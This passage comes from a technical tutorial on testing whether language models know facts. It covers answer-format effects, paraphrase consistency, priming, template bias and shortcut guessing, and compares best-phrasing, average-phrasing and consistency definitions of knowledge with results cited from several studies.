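The original reading of 4.4 nats was therefore almost no evidence that the model lacked the fact. It would have been strong evidence if the famous capitals had all had low losses. Famous facts are not perfect controls, because a model may have learned an obscure fact and still give it less probability than a famous one. Invented countries can also show whether "Canberra" is likely after any country name. It has 60% of the answer mass after "Australia", so if it has only 1% after the invented names, its probability depends on the country.

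The next step is to move the scoring position. With "Answer:" after the blank, the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.6 nats. The answer mass is now 0.92, and "Canberra" still has 60% of it, so nearly all of the change is in the format term. A loss that stayed high despite a large answer mass would suggest a missing fact but would not prove it, since Jang and colleagues' models could complete "The capital of X is" with facts that they could not supply after "Capital of X:".

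Solved examples can also make the expected answer clearer. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, put four examples before each incomplete sentence. With examples from random relations, Llama 3 8B averaged 52.1% accuracy across many phrasings. With examples from the same relation, phrased in varying ways, it averaged 68.7%, and the spread between the best and worst selections of phrasings narrowed from 20.3 points to 12.4. The model and the facts were the same, so the lower accuracy understated what the model could supply. Part of the gain may have come from better guesses, because examples from one relation also narrow the range of plausible answers.

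Even one related sentence can have this effect. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russia's main language before the prompt, the top tokens became "Spanish", "Spain" and the beginning of "Castilian". For the Australian prompt, the tester could first show the capitals of Japan, Kenya and Peru, each written after its blank. If the loss on "Canberra" directly after the underscores then falls to 0.7 nats, the examples have fixed the format problem. The examples should not include "Canberra", and the tester should repeat the controls with the same examples.

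The seventh check is to use several phrasings, and several names for the subject if it has them. *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT-large named Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". For each of four older models, less than 40% of predictions stayed the same when the researchers varied the subject's name. If the small model names Canberra in eight of ten phrasings and Sydney in two, that is good evidence of knowledge. If it names Canberra in only one of ten, the result would need the checks on guessing described below.

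Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when Calderon and colleagues asked in the order of the source text, and 74% when they reversed the order. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. A model that fails to answer "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" may therefore still recognise the right answer from a list of options.

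Last, let the model write its answer, preferably several times. Calderon and colleagues collected eight responses per question and calculated

grade = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

They left out responses that were only partly correct or did not attempt an answer. The grade is therefore similar to the reference answer's share of the answer mass. If the small model writes "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" once and a remark about kangaroos once, its grade is 6/7, or 0.86. A model judge can make mistakes too, so the tester should read some of the responses. With these results, the 4.4 nats after the blank were a format failure.

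A wrong written answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that further training lowered a model's exact-match score on written answers to trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8. The model's multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, and the first token of the reference answer ranked first almost as often as before. The paper concludes that the model had lost access to facts it still stored. But if the first token still ranked first, some of the drop may come from later tokens, or from replies that contained the right answer without matching the reference exactly. A tester who finds such a gap should check where the written replies depart from the reference.

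### High probability without knowledge

Conversely, a high probability doesn't prove that the model has learned a fact. The model may have predicted the answer from the subject's name, the template or another word in the prompt.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model can complete with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. For 510 of these, the model probably relied on a shortcut such as the form of a name. In a separate count, they judged that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts, because few people read the Wikipedia pages about their subjects.

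Their method, PRISM, sorts a model's predictions with three criteria:

- The prediction has the right type, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. This excludes continuations such as "the".
- The same prediction is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. Otherwise it counts as guesswork.
- The model probably memorised the fact, judging by the subject's Wikipedia page views, and no shortcut explains the prediction. The shortcuts are words that the subject and answer share, the form of a person's name, and a bias in the template.

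Saynova and colleagues invented people with a name generator to collect clear cases of models relying on shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made confident predictions of the right type for 1,868 invented facts, and Llama 2 13B did so for 2,062. The models could not have learned anything about these people, yet their predictions were stable across paraphrases. Agreement between phrasings therefore does not rule out a guess. PRISM uses page views as a rough substitute for checking the training data, so it may misjudge individual facts.

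A template can favour an answer before the model has any information about the subject. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) replaced the subject with a meaningless token. For "is affiliated with the (mask) religion", BERT-base then gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. They measured how far such predictions are from an even spread over the candidates, which is not quite the right standard, since a sensible guesser with no information would also favour the more common religions. Still, the result shows that a correct answer of "Christian" is weak evidence that the model knows anything about a particular subject.

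Xu and colleagues then calculated the accuracy of always giving the answer that the template favours. On LAMA, it was 5.23% with the original handwritten templates and 16.47% with prompts they had optimised on training facts. On a dataset where all answers are equally common, it was below 2% for both. When the researchers subtracted the template's contribution from BERT's hidden state, accuracy on LAMA fell for every kind of prompt, by up to 16.7 points. But some individual answers improved, so template bias can hide a model's knowledge as well as make it seem to know more than it does. For example, BERT had named Christianity as the religion of Albanians, and after the subtraction it gave the reference answer, "Muslim".

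*Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) compares the rank of the correct answer with and without the subject in the prompt. The correlation between the two ranks was 0.26 for LAMA's templates and 0.43 for the most biased optimised prompts. If the subject alone determined the ranking, the correlation should be close to zero, apart from any tendency for common answers to be easier to recall.

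An answer also becomes more probable if it has already appeared in the prompt. Niu and colleagues found this effect for any token, even a random word such as "Promotion", in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The token's probability often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, which lowers the loss on it by 2.3 to 4.6 nats. False statements in the context had a stronger effect than true ones. A tester who puts "Canberra" in an introductory sentence can therefore lower the loss on that word without learning anything about what the model knows.

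*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of priming for whole sentences as

priming effect = average ln P(token given context and question) − average ln P(token given question)

The formula averages over the tokens of the sentence, and a tester can apply it to an answer too. If an introductory sentence raises the log probability of "Canberra" as much for an invented country as for Australia, the gain comes from priming.

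Priming a model with a wrong answer can make a fact it knows look missing. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put a misleading word before sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. For "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of", the log probability of the correct answer, "Moscow", was −1.2. Adding "Kiev?" in front lowered it to −6.1 (a 4.9-nat increase in loss, if the logarithms are natural) and gave "Kiev" a probability of almost 1. Removing the extra word would reveal the problem, but checking the answer mass would not, because nearly all the probability was still on cities.

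The failure rate depended on the type of wrong word. In a test of 7,034 facts from relations such as place of birth, a random wrong word made BERT-large fail on 22% of the facts it had known. A correct answer for another subject in the same relation made it fail on 48%, and one of its own highly ranked wrong answers on 60%. It still failed on 41% when 20 neutral sentences separated the highly ranked wrong answer from the test sentence. BERT-large is from 2018. Niu and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have the same tendency, but don't show that it changes their answers as often.

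### Whether one successful phrasing proves knowledge

Petroni and colleagues treated LAMA scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, which encouraged other researchers to search for better prompts. If a correct answer to any phrasing proved knowledge, every increase in score from a better prompt would reveal more of what the model knew.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this assumption. Their method, OptiPrompt, keeps the model fixed and replaces the words of a template with vectors that it adjusts on training facts. It raised BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% with handwritten templates to 48.6%. None of the training facts appeared in the test. But even without a language model, always giving the most common answer in the training facts for each relation scored 17.3% on LAMA, and a simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's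 name scored 24.6%. The classifier had learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name is usually a member of FIFA.

Zhong and colleagues also optimised prompts for a network with BERT's structure but random parameters, which cannot have stored any facts. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for strings of words, found none that did. With the trained model, however, AutoPrompt's prompt for the position a person held was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which produced "bishop" for every person in the test.

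To estimate how much of the improvement came from the training facts, they called a test fact easy if the simple classifier or a retrained random network could predict it, and hard otherwise:

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt improved accuracy almost entirely on easy facts. OptiPrompt also gained nearly 9 points on hard ones, so it probably brought out some knowledge that the handwritten templates missed. Zhong and colleagues caution that a better classifier might predict some of the hard facts too.

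Searching among ordinary phrasings has a similar problem. Suppose a model that lacks a fact has a 5% chance of guessing it in each phrasing. If the guesses were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 phrasings would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real guesses are correlated, so the chance would be lower, but it still grows as the tester adds phrasings.

One correct answer is therefore good evidence that a model has learned a fact only if the answer is hard to guess and the tester did not search for a phrasing that produces it. A model that gives a person's exact date of birth in its first response has very probably learned it, but if it answers "bishop" after the tester has tuned the prompt, it may have learned nothing about the person.

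### Three definitions of knowing a fact

When a model answers correctly in some phrasings and not in others, the tester has to decide what counts as knowing, and that decision can change the results considerably. Cao and colleagues wrote at least five equivalent templates for each of 32 relations. BERT-large's average accuracy was 46.7% with the best template for each relation and 23.5% with the worst. For the relation about which languages people speak, it was 65.4% with one template and 3.9% with another. The ranking of the four models also changed with the template in almost every relation.

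Under the *best-phrasing* definition, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly in at least one phrasing. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that LAMA-style studies in effect use this definition, since they require only one successful sentence. It keeps testers from mistaking an awkward prompt for missing knowledge. It suits a check on unlearning, because a fact that returns in any ordinary phrasing is still in the model. It also suits a developer who will use one fixed prompt. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the maximum score across prompts for this case and advises developers to confirm the winning prompt on new items. Testers should also include invented facts, since this definition leaves the most room for lucky guesses.

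Under the *average-phrasing* definition, knowledge is a matter of degree, so the model that names Canberra in eight of ten phrasings scores 0.8. An average suits comparisons between models because it is less sensitive to one unusually good or bad prompt. *State of What Art?* recommends it to developers who report results for a new model. But a score of 0.5 could mean the model answers half the facts in every phrasing, or every fact in half the phrasings. The average also depends on which phrasings the tester includes. If five of ten place the scoring position directly after a blank, the average mostly measures the format.

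*State of What Art?* also combines the maximum and the average:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a rhyme-finding task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best prompt but averaged only 0.17 across prompts. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A model that scored 0.6 with every prompt would rank higher, with a combined score of 0.6, although its best result is lower. The paper recommends this score for choosing one model for several applications.

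The *consistency* definition requires the same correct answer across phrasings, as in Calderon and colleagues' rule that a model must pass all four questions. It suits products whose users need the right answer however they word the question. The standard becomes harder to meet as the tester adds phrasings. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of ten phrasings and the results are independent, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

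Zhao and colleagues instead measure the share of pairs of phrasings that produce the same answer. With eight answers of "Canberra" and two of "Sydney", 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 64%. Ten wrong answers of "Sydney" would score 100%, so a tester has to report accuracy as well. Three BERT models scored 15% to 17%. Llama 3 8B scored 22% with random solved examples and 40% with examples that used the same template as the test sentence.

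Some philosophical definitions of knowledge also require consistency with related facts. In Fierro and colleagues' version of one, a model must have high confidence in a true claim compared with its alternatives, accept what follows from it, and reject what contradicts it. Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs, so by this definition it does not know that platypuses are mammals. A more practical definition, which requires related predictions to be right only most of the time, would count the fact as known. Requiring every consequence to be right is probably too strict for a fill-in-the-blank test, because many people who know that platypuses are mammals would make the same mistake.

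Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The definition of knowledge with the broadest support, which 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists accepted, requires a true belief that comes from aiming at the truth. This excludes lucky guesses, but researchers have no established way to test for it in a language model. Tests with invented subjects and PRISM's checks for shortcuts are a partial substitute, because they can show that a model would have given the same answer without knowing the fact, which counting correct phrasings cannot show.
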